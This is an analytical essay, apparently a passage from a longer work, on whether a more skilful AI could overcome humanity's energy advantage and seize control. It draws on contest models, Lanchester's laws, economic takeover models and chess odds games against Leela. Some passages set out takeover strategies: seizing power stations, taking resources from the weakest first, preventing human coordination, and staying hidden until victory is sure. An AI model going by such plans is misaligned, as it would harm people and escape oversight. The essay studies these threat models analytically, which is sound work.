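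If the agent became strong enough to take the power stations at little risk, and still gained from having them, maximising expected utility would favour taking them, unless it cared about their owners or expected to do better by trading with them. Later, it might be able to build its own supply in space. The sun gives off about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, nearly 20 trillion times what humanity uses, so taking over the electricity grid would add almost nothing. People might then be safe from an agent that wanted their energy, but its waste heat and need for land could still harm them, and it might see them as a threat to its plans.

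## Models of how much skill offsets how much energy

An agent deciding whether to seize a power station has to estimate its chance of winning. Economists calculate such chances with a contest success function, a formula that turns what each side commits to a contest into a probability of victory. Gordon Tullock devised the best-known one to study firms that lobby for government favours. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, pointed out that the same mathematics covers wars, lawsuits, strikes and election campaigns. With a term for skill added, the formula is

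*p* = (*qR*)^*m* / [(*qR*)^*m* + (*q′R′*)^*m*]

Here *R* is a side's resources and *q* its skill, so *qR* is its effective strength. Primes mark the opponent's values. The exponent *m* sets how much a lead in strength affects the chance of winning. Jia and Skaperdas (2011), in *Technologies of Conflict*, call contests with a low *m* noisy. As *m* approaches 0, each side's chance of winning approaches one half, and as *m* grows without limit, the stronger side's chance approaches 1.

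At *m* = 1 the formula works like a raffle, in which a side's chance of winning equals its share of the tickets. Jia and Skaperdas also describe a version in which each side makes many independent attempts and only its best one counts. A side that makes ten times as many attempts as its opponent has a ten-in-eleven chance of making the best one.

Suppose a side has one hundredth of its opponent's resources. Its chance of winning is then as follows.

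| Skill relative to the opponent | *m* = ½ | *m* = 1 | *m* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 24 per cent | 9 per cent | 1 per cent |
| 100 times | 50 per cent | 50 per cent | 50 per cent |
| 1,000 times | 76 per cent | 91 per cent | 99 per cent |

Whatever *m* is, it takes a hundredfold advantage in skill to cancel a hundredfold disadvantage in resources. Premise O3 of the optimisation argument then amounts to the claim that the more capable agent's advantage in skill is a larger ratio than its disadvantage in resources.

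Skill has no agreed scale, but the formula provides one, because the odds between two sides with equal resources are (*q*/*q′*)^*m*. At *m* = 1, an agent with "1,000 times the skill" of an opponent with equal resources wins 1,000 contests for each one it loses.

Even an almost perfect record in contests with equal resources isn't enough to work out how large a resource disadvantage an agent could overcome. Suppose an agent wins a million such contests for every one it loses. If *m* is 1, it could have a millionfold disadvantage in resources and still win half the time. If *m* is 2, it could do so with only a thousandfold disadvantage, and if *m* is 6, only a tenfold one. Finding out how large a disadvantage it could overcome requires contests with unequal resources.

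Jia and Skaperdas found very few attempts to estimate such functions from real wars, partly because good data on battles are scarce.

### What the formula takes for granted

Because the formula multiplies skill by resources, an agent with no resources has no chance, however skilled it is, like the strategist in the sealed cell. The formula also puts no ceiling on skill, so doubling *q* always helps as much as doubling *R*. Some contests do have one. In noughts and crosses, a careful child can force a draw against any opponent, so a superintelligence would gain nothing from its extra ability. War and business are far more complicated, and nobody knows how far below the ceiling people now perform.

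The position of skill in the formula also matters. Jia and Skaperdas give a version for sides with unequal advantages, such as a defender in a strong position, in which the multiplier sits outside the exponent:

*p* = *aR*^*m* / (*aR*^*m* + *a′R′*^*m*)

The two versions agree if *a* equals *q*^*m*. But suppose "1,000 times the skill" means that *a* is 1,000 times *a′*. With one hundredth of the resources and *m* = 2, the skilled side's strength is 1,000 against 10,000, and it wins 9 per cent of the time, compared with 99 per cent under the other version. Which version applies is a factual question about the kind of contest.

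Hirshleifer had a different complaint about Tullock's formula. A side that commits nothing loses everything to an opponent that commits a penny, so two unarmed neighbours would each have an overwhelming reason to arm, and peace could never last. He proposed a formula that depends on the difference between the sides' efforts, *C* and *C′*, instead of their ratio:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(*k*(*C′* − *C*)))

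In one of his examples, *k* is 0.04 and each side values the prize at 100. If neither side has armed, the first unit of effort raises a side's chance of winning by about one percentage point. That increase is worth 1 and the effort costs 1, so neither side gains by starting to arm. A more valuable prize would make arming worthwhile.

In another example, one side values the prize at 400 and the other at 100. The first commits about 66 units of effort, while the second commits none and still gets 6.7 per cent of the prize. If the second side matched the first's effort, it would spend 66 units to win half the prize, a share it values at only 50.

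Hirshleifer thought the ratio formula suited open battlefields where both sides are well informed, and the difference formula suited contests with places to hide, poor information and victors who tire. People resisting a machine might benefit from some of those conditions. In his examples, one side can also dominate without a battle if the other sees no point in resisting, and two rivals may leave each other alone if the prize is small.

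### Lanchester's two laws

Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer, wrote down equations for the losses in a battle during the First World War. MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, derives their consequences. Suppose *N* units on one side each disable *a* enemy units an hour, and *N′* units on the other side each disable *a′*. If everyone can see and shoot at everyone else, the losses are

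d*N*/d*t* = −*a′N′* and d*N′*/d*t* = −*aN*

Dividing one equation by the other and integrating shows that *aN*² − *a′N′*² stays constant throughout the battle. If this difference starts positive, the second side reaches zero first. A side's fighting strength is therefore *aN*², its effectiveness per unit times the square of its numbers. Numbers are squared because an extra soldier both adds to his own side's fire and spreads the enemy's fire over more targets.

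This is Lanchester's square law. Under it, a side outnumbered ten to one needs more than 100 times the effectiveness per unit to win.

In the linear law, a side's strength is its effectiveness times its numbers, *aN*, so a side outnumbered ten to one needs more than ten times the effectiveness to win. The law applies to hand-to-hand fighting, where most of a larger army has to wait its turn, and to artillery fired blindly into an area, where a larger force also offers more targets. A side outnumbered 100 to one but 1,000 times as effective would win under the linear law, which requires a factor of more than 100, and lose under the square law, which requires more than 10,000.

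Neither law leaves anything to chance. Hirshleifer treats Lanchester's equations as the limiting case of Tullock's formula in which *m* is infinite.

Real battles fit both laws badly. *The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model* (2025) tested the square law on Kursk, the German–Soviet tank battle of 1943, and found it predicted worse than a simple average of the data. The law did better on American forces at Iwo Jima in 1945, where in one of three scenarios it explained about as much as the paper's own model. *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) lists applications of Lanchester's equations to Iwo Jima, Kursk, the Ardennes and the war in Ukraine, and calls some of the results unsatisfactory because chance plays a large part in combat.

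MacKay finds the poor fit unsurprising, because the square law describes constant slaughter without tactics, and few people keep accurate records in those conditions. He also discusses a general version that replaces the square with an exponent fitted to the data, but he considers it of little use for prediction because the best-fitting exponent varies so much between battles. One analysis of a range of battles implies an exponent of about 0.7, which means a side outnumbered ten to one would need only five times the effectiveness. Estimates of the effectiveness needed to offset a tenfold disadvantage in numbers therefore range from 5 to 100 times, even for a kind of conflict people have studied for a century.

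### Choosing the terms of the fight

A skilled commander can also affect which law applies. In MacKay's example, one army has twice as many units as the other, but the smaller army's units are three times as effective. In a single battle the larger army wins, since 2² is more than 3. If the smaller army can split the larger one in half and fight the halves in turn, it destroys both and keeps nearly 60 per cent of its own force.

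Under the square law, splitting an enemy into *n* equal groups and fighting them one at a time divides its strength by *n*. The side outnumbered a hundred to one but with 1,000 times the effectiveness could therefore win by splitting its opponent into more than ten such groups.

MacKay also models a small, far more effective force that can always find targets, fighting a large force in which only a few units can use their weapons at any time. Suppose the small force has 100 units, each again 1,000 times as effective, and the large force has 10,000. By the time the small force has lost half its units, the large one is down to about 67. Under the ordinary square law, the large force would have won.

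These cases favour the optimisation argument, because they mean a fixed multiplier understates what skill can do. But the larger side can plan too. Its best course is to combine its forces quickly, before the smaller side can defeat them one at a time, and that may not take much skill.

The laws also affect how an agent should divide its energy among its forces. Suppose it has 100 kilowatts, enough to run either 100 drones at 1 kilowatt each or ten at 10 kilowatts each. If a drone's effectiveness is proportional to its power and one hit destroys either kind, then under the square law the small drones have a strength of 1 × 100², or 10,000, and the large ones 10 × 10², or 1,000.

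MacKay does a similar calculation for support troops. If each fighter's effectiveness is proportional to the number of supporters per fighter, an army under the square law is strongest with half its people in support. By the same calculation, an agent that had to divide its energy between planning and acting would do best to use half of it on planning, if planning helped in the same proportion.

### Taking from the weakest first

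So far, the newcomer has faced all of its opponent's resources at once. Its chances improve a great deal if it can take on one holder of those resources at a time.

Suppose an AI with ten times the skill of any person starts with one unit of resources, and 100 people have one unit each. With *m* = 1, it has a 9 per cent chance against all 100 together. If it fights them one by one and keeps what it wins, its chance in the first contest is 10/11, in the second 20/21, in the third 30/31 and so on. Its chance of winning all 100 contests is the product of these, about 60 per cent. Most of the danger to the AI comes early, and by the last contest it is almost certain to win.

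The paperclip-making AI in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, by the economist Joshua Gans, climbs a ranking of people in much the same way. He borrows the setting from a theory of "jungle" economies, in which the stronger party takes what the weaker one has. An agent that is strong enough uses up no resources by taking, but the AI has to spend resources to become stronger.

Gans proves that the AI will take everything if each step up the strength ranking always gains it more resources than it uses. For example, suppose the population's resources total 1, spread evenly, and becoming stronger than a fraction *y* of the population uses *y*²/4. The AI's net gain, *y* − *y*²/4, rises until *y* = 1, so it takes everything and has 0.75 left for paperclips. If becoming stronger uses *y*² instead, the net gain is greatest at *y* = ½, so the AI stops there and the stronger half of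 the population keep their property.

The model doesn't allow people to form coalitions. In the example with 100 people, banding together at the start would cut the AI's chance from 60 per cent to 9 per cent. Defence against such an agent therefore depends on people noticing it early and cooperating, and the AI would have good reason to prevent both.

Gans's main result is that a paperclip AI would never switch on an AI specialised in gaining power. He assumes that an AI can improve itself only by switching on other, specialised AIs, and that gaining power takes an AI specialised in doing so. Switching one on would give the paperclip AI the same problem people have with AI, because the new system would be stronger and would have a different goal. The new system would put everything it took into gaining more power, leaving the paperclip AI with no paperclips. Gans concludes that the paperclip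 AI would instead build research AIs, which it could control, and get its resources by trade.

One objection is that the paperclip AI could design its helper to hand over everything it acquires. Gans replies that the helper could never be certain that it had enough power or that its job was over, so it would keep accumulating power. He concedes that the result fails if an AI can improve itself and keep its original goals, and says his paper can't settle whether that is possible. Copying raises a similar difficulty, because a control problem in his sense needs two agents with different interests, and an exact copy of a paperclip AI running on more machines would have the same goal. The result also assumes that the AI foresees the danger. An AI that misjudged its ability to control a helper might switch one on anyway, as people might.

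Gans's claim that people cannot be worse off if the AI only trades is too strong. If the AI bids up the price of electricity, people who sell it gain, but people who need to buy it lose.

### Fourteen doublings

Each of these models starts from a ratio of resources, which is easy to estimate for energy. Colossus 2, at 946 megawatts, uses about one part in 21,000 of the 20 terawatts that humanity directs. A single site of that size would have to double its power between 14 and 15 times to match the human supply. Pilz and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the power needs of the leading AI clusters had been doubling every year. At that rate, the largest site would match that supply in a little over 14 years.

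This compares the site's electricity with an energy total that includes waste heat. A gas-fired power station burns roughly two joules of fuel for each joule of electricity, so counting the site's fuel instead of its electricity would remove about one doubling. Growth of 2 per cent a year in the human supply would instead lengthen the 14 years by about five months.

In the first contest formula, an agent has an even chance of winning once its share of the energy, multiplied by its lead in skill, equals its opponents' share. A more skilled agent would therefore not need to match the whole supply. The table gives the time a single site starting at 946 megawatts would need to reach that point.

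| Lead in skill | Power for an even chance | Doublings | Doubling every 6 months | Doubling every year | Doubling every 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 terawatts | 14.4 | 7.2 years | 14.4 years | 28.7 years |
| 10 times | 2 terawatts | 11.0 | 5.5 years | 11.0 years | 22.1 years |
| 100 times | 200 gigawatts | 7.7 | 3.9 years | 7.7 years | 15.4 years |
| 1,000 times | 20 gigawatts | 4.4 | 2.2 years | 4.4 years | 8.8 years |

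Each tenfold gain in skill saves a little over three doublings. The table assumes that one agent controls everything the site uses and that humanity turns its entire energy supply against that agent. Neither assumption is realistic, because people own and run the sites, and most of the world's energy would go on heating homes and moving lorries even in a war.

### Could one agent outgrow everyone else?

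People have brought about the yearly doubling by paying for chips, turbines and buildings that thousands of firms make. If the rest of the economy grew as fast as the largest site, the site's share would stay at one part in 21,000. An agent has to grow faster than everyone else put together to gain dominance through energy. Hanson and Yudkowsky disagree about whether a single AI could do that.

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, treats this as a question about the returns on reinvested thought, meaning how much more intelligence an AI gains by using its intelligence to improve AI. He compares this with a nuclear reactor, where the key number is *k*, the average number of neutrons each neutron produces. The first reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, had a *k* of 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly only because a small share of the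 neutrons came out late. If *k* had been 1.0006 without counting the late neutrons, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second.

If *k* is below 1 for thought, self-improvement dies out. The argument for a *k* below 1 is that most search problems grow exponentially, so improvement rises only with the logarithm of the work done. A million units of work would then yield about 13.8 units of improvement, and reinvesting those would add only about 0.00001 more.

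Yudkowsky mentions chess programs as evidence. Giving a fixed program exponentially more computing power raises its Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength, only linearly. But each equal gain in rating multiplies the odds of winning by the same factor. If each doubling of computing power added 100 points, ten doublings would give odds of more than 300 to 1 against the original program. Returns that look poor on the rating scale can therefore still be enough to win nearly every contest. Better algorithms had also recently improved chess programs much faster than better hardware had.

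The second possibility is that *k* is slightly above 1. Yudkowsky attributes this view roughly to Hanson, though he notes that Hanson had not confirmed the description. On this view, the world economy is already full of clever agents who reinvest their discoveries, and it has grown roughly exponentially for decades. One AI would be a small addition to an economy of more than seven billion people. Most of the advances it used would come from others, so it would grow with the economy instead of outpacing it. The economy could still grow very fast. In Hanson's models, it doubles in between a month and a year once machines can do skilled work.

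Yudkowsky argues for a *k* well above 1. People have never been able to use the gains from farming or science to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons, whereas an AI could rewrite its software and buy or steal time on more computers without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory. He also argues that human ancestors did not need exponentially more evolution for each substantial gain in intelligence, though he calls his summary of that evidence "incredibly oversimplified". In his scenario, the AI becomes clever enough to predict how proteins fold, orders custom molecules from laboratories by email and uses them to build molecular factories. DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved the protein-folding step in 2020 without such a takeoff, so that ability alone was not enough.

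In Yudkowsky's scenario, skill rises first, on existing machines, and energy follows. If Cannell is right about hardware, most of the early rise in skill would have to come from better software. Construction would slow the later stages, since a mind that thinks a thousand times faster still has to wait for concrete to set, unless it finds a way to build without it.

Hanson's argument is weaker if "one AI" means a whole data centre acting as a single agent. On Cannell's figures, Colossus 2 could hold enough human-level minds to make up a large part of any research field. But other companies have large sites too, and they could copy an improvement once they learned of it. If rivals have equal means and always copy the leader's position after a fixed delay, the leader's advantage can't exceed

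2^(delay ÷ doubling time)

An AI that doubled its capability every month, with rivals three months behind, would be at most eight times as capable as they were. If it doubled only once a year, the same three months would make it just 19 per cent more capable. To be 21,000 times as capable, it would have to keep doubling every month and stay more than 14 months ahead. So the dispute depends on both how quickly an AI could improve and how well it could keep its improvements from spreading.

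## Chess experiments in which the stronger player starts with less

Chess offers a direct test of O3, the premise that enough skill can outweigh a large disadvantage in means. Ordinary games measure a player's skill. When two players are badly matched, the stronger one can give odds by starting without some pieces. Experimenters can therefore vary skill and material independently.

The Elo system turns the results of ordinary games into ratings. If one player's rating is *D* points above another's, the stronger player's expected share of the points, with a draw counting as half, is

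1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400))

A player rated 400 above an opponent therefore scores ten points for every one conceded, and a player rated 800 above scores a hundred. In the ratings of FIDE, the international chess federation, a typical international master is at about 2400 and a typical grandmaster at about 2500. Lichess, the website that hosted most of the games below, has its own ratings, which are well above FIDE's for strong players.

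Players usually count a pawn as 1 point of material, a knight or bishop as 3, a rook as 5 and a queen as 9, so each side starts with 39 points, not counting the king. A player who starts without a knight has 8 per cent less material, without a rook 13 per cent less, and without a queen 23 per cent less.

### An amateur against Stockfish

In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* (2023), the blogger titotal described playing odds games against Stockfish 14, one of the strongest chess programs, with some of Stockfish's pieces removed at the start. He used the strongest setting Lichess offered. He put his own rating at about 1100 and Stockfish's at 3549, which gave him roughly one chance in 1.3 million of winning an ordinary game.

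| Stockfish starts without | Its material | titotal's results |
|---|---|---|
| A knight | 36 points | Lost every game |
| A rook | 34 points | One win in about 50 games |
| Two bishops | 33 points | Two wins and two losses |
| A queen | 30 points | One loss in ten games |

He tried to avoid blunders and exchanged pieces whenever he could. With an extra queen, he began ahead by 39 points of material to 30, a lead of 30 per cent. Once both sides had lost all their knights and bishops, the score was 27 to 18, a lead of 50 per cent. The exchanges also left Stockfish fewer pieces to set traps with. The extra rook helped him much less than the two bishops did, because a rook starts in the corner and usually does little until late in the game. By then Stockfish had often won back most of the difference.

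titotal was answering a comparison by Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. Miles had likened humanity fighting a superhuman AI to an amateur playing a grandmaster, and argued that there was no point in discussing the details because the amateur should simply expect to lose. titotal replied that the same reasoning would make it "obvious" that Stockfish could beat him without its queen, and it couldn't. He concluded that for any level of intelligence there is some disadvantage in resources too large to overcome. He also suggested that people working with a weaker but more controllable AI might defeat a much cleverer one.

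The value of an extra piece depends on the skill of the player who has it. As a child, titotal often lost to his father even when his father played without a queen. He quotes the grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who estimated that an extra knight is worth about 1,000 rating points to an international master, about 600 to a player rated 1800, and perhaps 50 to an average eight-year-old. This is a problem for E2, the premise that an agent with more energy can do more, because weak players often gain nothing from extra resources.

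*Just How Good Are Modern Chess Computers?* reports that its author, a player rated 1300, also beat Stockfish at queen odds. He thought Carlsen, the best human player, would beat him without a queen, even though Stockfish is far stronger than Carlsen in ordinary chess. He guessed that Stockfish was bad at playing without a queen, and that an engine trained to play with missing pieces would beat him easily.

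### Engines trained to play from behind

In 2020 the engine Komodo played the grandmaster David Smerdon at knight odds, meaning it started each game without one of its knights. Smerdon lost the first game through a blunder and won the next five. Komodo Dragon, a version of the same engine, had won 3 games, drawn 8 and lost 10 in knight-odds matches against grandmasters by the time the developers of Leela Chess Zero began specialising their own engine for odds games.

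Leela is an open-source chess engine that evaluates positions with a neural network. LeelaKnightOdds, a version that starts without one of its knights, went online in November 2023. It won 24 games, lost 5 and drew 2 against grandmasters rated around 2500, but its first version lost 7–3 to a stronger grandmaster, David Navara, in March 2024. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) describes how the developers then retrained the network on knight-odds games against a program that imitates strong human players. The retrained version won 14, drew 2 and lost 2 of its 18 games against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman, with 15 minutes a side and 10 seconds added per move.

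Leela outscored Lenderman by five to one, the same ratio by which Smerdon had earlier outscored Komodo. If the two grandmasters were equally strong, Leela performed about 560 Elo points better than Komodo at the same handicap. The matches were short, so the figure is rough, but later results also favour Leela. Giorgio (2024), in *Amazing results of LeelaKnightOdds-Dev*, quotes Kaufman's tally of its games against three of the world's top fifty players, with three minutes a side and two seconds added per move. Leela won 27, drew 11 and lost none.

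Hikaru Nakamura, then the world number two, tried the same handicap and time limit in 2025 and lost 14–2, as The Spectator reported. He won only the first game. That was still a good result by his peers' standards. According to figures quoted in *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* (chrisw, 2025), top-fifty players had previously scored just 4 per cent against that version in 80 games.

Nakamura expected to do much better with an extra rook. Kaufman (2025), in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, reports that Nakamura lost that match too, by 9½ to 4½, although he had the advantage of moving first in eight of the fourteen games. Nakamura had earlier drawn a match against LeelaQueenOdds with about a minute for each player.

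LeelaQueenOdds is the version most relevant to titotal's experiment. In early 2024, before the retraining, *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* put its strength at about 1800 on Lichess's scale for games of around 15 minutes a side. By the end of the year, Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) gave a range of 2000 to 2700, depending on the time limit. The table gives estimates, made between March 2025 and March 2026, of how strong an opponent has to be for an even match at each handicap.

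| Leela starts without | Blitz (3 to 5 minutes a side), Lichess rating | Classical (90 minutes a side), FIDE rating |
|---|---|---|
| A knight | 3200 | 2600 |
| A rook | 3050 | 2400 |
| Two knights | | 2000 |
| A queen, against an opponent without a knight | 2800 | |
| A queen | 2550 | |

Carlsen's Lichess blitz rating was 3131 when the blitz figure for knight odds came out. titotal's was 1200. If the Elo formula held over a gap as wide as the one between titotal and LeelaQueenOdds, titotal would score about one point in 2,400 blitz games against it.

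Most of these figures come from Kaufman, who runs the odds engines on his home computers and wants them to do well. But the games are public, including those the engines lost to Navara and others.

So titotal was wrong about what an extra queen guarantees against the best available opponent. His more general claim still holds, since every handicap in the table evens the game at some level of human skill. The engines' builders had also misjudged that level. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* says that when the project began, nobody imagined it would beat grandmasters by wide margins at rook odds in games of medium length. Anyone who used Stockfish's record in 2023 to estimate how much material a superhuman player could give away would have set the limit far too low.

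### Playing for likely mistakes

*Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* explains the change with rock, paper, scissors. A player who picks each option at random a third of the time can't be exploited, but also can't exploit anyone else. Against an opponent who plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, the random player breaks even on average. Someone who always plays paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, but an opponent who notices can switch to scissors.

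Ordinary engines assume that the opponent will find the best reply. This works well when the sides are equal, but an engine that starts without its queen is losing whatever it plays, so the assumption gives it little help in choosing a move. This difficulty came up in a dispute over one position from a match against the grandmaster Awonder Liang. Brunetti (2024), in *GM Awonder Liang vs Leela Knight Odds Rapid match*, defended giving up a rook, and Kaufman asked in the same thread why that should count as better than a king move if both lose against perfect play.

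Expected utility can supply an answer, because it weighs each outcome by its probability against the actual opponent. Suppose an engine in a losing position can either make a quiet move or set a trap with only one good reply. After the quiet move, a master wins 95 per cent of games and loses the rest, so the move is worth 0.05 points to the engine. After the trap, the master finds the good reply seven times in ten and wins. Any other reply leaves the game level, which is worth half a point on average, so the trap is worth 0.3 × 0.5, or 0.15 points. Against a perfect opponent, both moves would be worth nothing.

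Avoiding exchanges also helps the side with less material because, as Kaufman points out, it is better to be behind by 9 to 8 than by 5 to 4. Making exchanges helped titotal, who had more material, for the same reason. Kaufman thinks this holds against engines as well as people, so the specialised versions probably do more than set traps for humans.

Stockfish may also have played poorly because it had little experience of positions with so many pieces missing. Similarly, when a bishop was missing, Leela's ordinary networks seemed to evaluate positions as if it were still there, and they overlooked the pawn weaknesses its absence left. Retraining gave the engine both practice in such positions and a more realistic opponent, so we can't tell from the results how much each contributed.

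*The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* announced LeelaPieceOdds, a version of the Leela chess engine that can play with many combinations of its pieces missing, up to a queen and two rooks. It estimated roughly that each further point of missing material lowers the engine's strength by about 70 Elo. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* sorts a large number of the engine's public games by handicap, time limit and the human's rating. It reports that Leela overcame its disadvantage more often than not, but cautions that the records may overstate Leela's strength, because people who start winning move on to smaller handicaps while people who are losing keep trying. Players may also copy Leela's fast pace and play worse than usual. One user had played more than a thousand games, enough to distort the results for a whole rating group.

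The choice of missing pieces can matter more than their total value. A reader who had played perhaps fifteen ordinary games of chess beat LeelaPieceOdds when it started without its bishops and knights, after about nine failed attempts. That handicap is worth 12 points, the same as a queen and a knight. He thought he would have lost at queen-and-knight odds, because Leela would have had five pieces besides its pawns and king instead of three, and therefore many more ways to create trouble. His guess fits O1, under which skill is valuable for finding the few good plans among many, and so helps less when few plans are left.

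### How much the clock matters

Leela usually spends a second or two on each move whatever the time limit, so a longer game gives extra thinking time only to the human. In January 2025 the grandmaster Joel Benjamin played it eight times at knight odds, with an hour a side and 30 seconds added per move, conditions announced beforehand in Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025). Benjamin won two games, lost one and drew five, according to a report by Kaufman quoted in Blass's *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (2025). The day after the match ended, Fabiano Caruana, a far higher-rated player, played Leela at the same odds with three minutes a side and lost 8½ to ½.

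At one minute a side with no time added, LeelaQueenOdds had won 338 games, drawn 50 and lost 58 against opponents rated above 3000 on Lichess's scale for such games. Kaufman thought it might be a fair match for Carlsen at that speed. Even the best players needed either an extra second per move or two minutes a side to beat it overall.

titotal mentions no clock in his own games, so LeelaQueenOdds's blitz rating probably exaggerates how badly he would do against it under the conditions he had with Stockfish.

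### The Jerusalem match

In the most careful test, on 29 November 2025, nineteen strong players met at the Jerusalem chess club to play the Leela engines over the internet. Each side had 90 minutes, with 30 seconds added per move. Uri Blass organised the event and helped pay for it. The players could earn prize money for wins and draws, which gave them a reason to try hard, and playing in the same room ruled out secret help from a computer. Most used a real board and entered their moves online.

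Leela played 31 of the 38 games at rook odds, winning 18, drawing 8 and losing 5. Its opponents' average rating was 2166, so its 71 per cent score corresponds to a rating of 2321, which would be enough for a person to earn the FIDE master title if achieved over a similar number of games. In the 17 games against titled players it won 9, drew 5 and lost 3, a performance rating of 2417. Leela also won both games at knight odds. At two-knight odds it won one game, drew three (one because of a computer crash) and lost one.

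Leela had disadvantages beyond the handicap. It played at blitz speed, and one graphics card in Kaufman's home ran up to twelve games at once. The card's maker rates it at 575 watts, so with all twelve running it used roughly 48 watts per game, a little over twice what a human brain uses. Leela may also have done better than the figures show, because twelve of the seventeen players who received rook odds were between 12 and 23 years old, and young players often improve faster than their ratings.

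Beating Leela took very accurate play. Lichess's analysis compares each move with an engine's choice and gives the player an accuracy percentage. Every player who won scored at least 97%, and some lost despite scoring above 90%. Leela would gradually reduce its disadvantage until one serious error by its opponent made the game close, and then it usually won.

From these games the organisers estimated that an international master rated about 2400 would be evenly matched at rook odds, and a strong grandmaster rated about 2600 at knight odds. Against the world's top fifty in blitz, the same rook-odds engine had won 39, drawn 11 and lost 9, a performance rating of 2909. That is nearly 600 points above its Jerusalem result, compared with a usual difference of about 500 between the two speeds in human play, so more time seems to help people somewhat more in odds games than in ordinary ones.

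The estimate for knight odds also implies that a missing knight offsets roughly 1,000 rating points, since top engines are rated about 3600. Kaufman had suggested the same figure for strong players. With equal material, a player rated 1,000 points higher would score more than 300 points for every one conceded, yet giving up a knight, 8 per cent of the material, is enough to cancel that advantage. This corresponds to an exponent *m* of about 70 in the contest success function. A small lead in material is worth so much in chess because a careful player can exchange pieces until it decides the game. Nothing suggests that an extra 8 per cent of the world's electricity would be worth as much.

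### A grandmaster's prize in 2026

In early 2026 Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong titled player to win a series of 30 blitz games against a version of Leela that started without its queen while the opponent started without a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that after 300 games with three minutes a side, Leela had scored over 86 per cent against the strongest entrants. Kaufman then allowed an extra second per move, and international masters and grandmasters played more than 400 further games. Only Jeffery Xiong, one of the best blitz players in the world, came out ahead, winning 20–14 after losing more games than he won on his first day. The next best score was 25–32.

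Leela often kept the position blocked, so its opponents had trouble winning without giving back material. Beating it took more than 70 moves on average, and people often failed to win endgames while still a piece ahead. Players could draw fairly easily by repeating moves, but draws didn't help anyone win the prize. Xiong said that earlier practice against LeelaQueenOdds had helped him a lot. This suggests that the side with more material could also improve with practice, though few players were skilled enough for it to make a difference.

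### More computing or a better method

An engine can get stronger by searching more positions or by choosing better among those it searches. As Yudkowsky noted, extra computing raises a fixed engine's rating only slowly, and training has improved the odds engines more than extra computing plausibly could have. LeelaQueenOdds's rating rose from about 1800 in early 2024 to about 2550 in March 2025, though the comparison is loose because the two ratings are for different speeds. Gaining 750 points through computing alone would take about 180 times as much of it if each doubling added 100 points, and more than 30,000 times as much if each added 50.

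By comparison, *Just How Good Are Modern Chess Computers?* rates Stockfish 8, the leading engine of 2016, at 3378 and Stockfish 17 at 3640, so nine new versions added about 260 points at ordinary chess. The odds engines probably had more room to improve, because nobody had previously trained an engine for their task.

More computing may also have helped the odds engines. During Benjamin's match, the team raised Leela's limit from 20,000 to 30,000 positions per move. Leela had lost its first two games, but it won one and drew four of the five it played after the change. Over the following days, it played about 500 games against other opponents without a genuine loss. Kaufman acknowledged that the improvement might be a coincidence.

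A comment under *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* says that extra computing made earlier versions of Leela weaker once they had searched about 1,000 positions. Those versions searched as if the opponent would reply perfectly, so they abandoned a trap when a longer search revealed its flaw, even though a human opponent might well have fallen for it.

### What the board leaves out

titotal expected most of the differences between chess and a real conflict to favour the cleverer side, since real opponents can keep secrets, develop technology and persuade people to change sides. But he thought a newly discovered AI might face a far greater disadvantage than a missing queen, with the world's armies against it and humans controlling its electricity. A reader objected that discovering the AI would itself be a contest of wits, and that a superintelligence would stay hidden until it was sure of winning.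 Odds games can't settle that disagreement, because both players know from the start that they are opponents.

A chess player can't gain material during a game except by promoting a pawn. An AI might earn money or take over other people's machines, and its opponents could build more machines of their own. Players in an odds game also have no allies. The Jerusalem players could not use computers, but an amateur with an extra queen and Stockfish choosing the moves would almost certainly have beaten Leela. People facing a hostile AI could use other AI systems, if they could trust them.

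Chess players also cannot refuse to move or walk away with what they have. The nearest equivalent is a draw. At rook odds in Jerusalem, the humans won only 5 of 31 games but avoided losing in 13. The stronger agent must get its way to dominate, so a weaker side can prevent dominance by forcing a draw, which is easier than winning. The rules make the players' goals completely opposed, so the experiments don't address why the stronger side would compete at all.

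Leela's developers could let it practise playing from losing positions against an imitation of its opponents as often as they liked. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* quotes researchers who design safeguards for AI systems that might try to escape human control. These researchers list lack of practice among such a system's main disadvantages, because a failed attempt could get it caught and it might be unable to learn from the failure. Xiong lost to Leela on his first day and came back to win the prize, but an AI caught trying to seize a power station may never get a second attempt.

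## Energy, skill and dominance in nature and human history

An organism that captures more food can have more offspring, which capture more food in turn. Several scientists have tried to turn this into a general law, under which the organisms or societies that take in the most energy prevail.

### Lotka's principle

In 1886 the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann observed that living things compete above all for available energy, meaning energy that can do work. Lotka (1922), in *Contribution to the Energetics of Evolution*, argued that natural selection therefore favours the organisms best at capturing available energy and directing it towards preserving their species. At first, such organisms only divert energy from their competitors. But if an energy source is still untapped, a species that can use it will spread, and the total flow of energy through living things will rise.

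The flow can rise because there is more living matter or because the same matter turns over faster. Lotka's example was American farming, which then produced 1.37 × 10¹⁴ kilocalories of food a year (about 18 gigawatts), enough for 105 million people. If crops grew twice as fast and farmers harvested twice a year, the same land could feed twice as many people with the same average amount of crop standing in the fields.

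Lotka concluded that selection tends to maximise the flow of energy "so far as compatible with the constraints", but admitted that he had not established what that phrase meant. He warned that evolution need not maximise the flow, because selection can only work on the types of organism that happen to arise. He thought suitable types would probably appear sooner or later.

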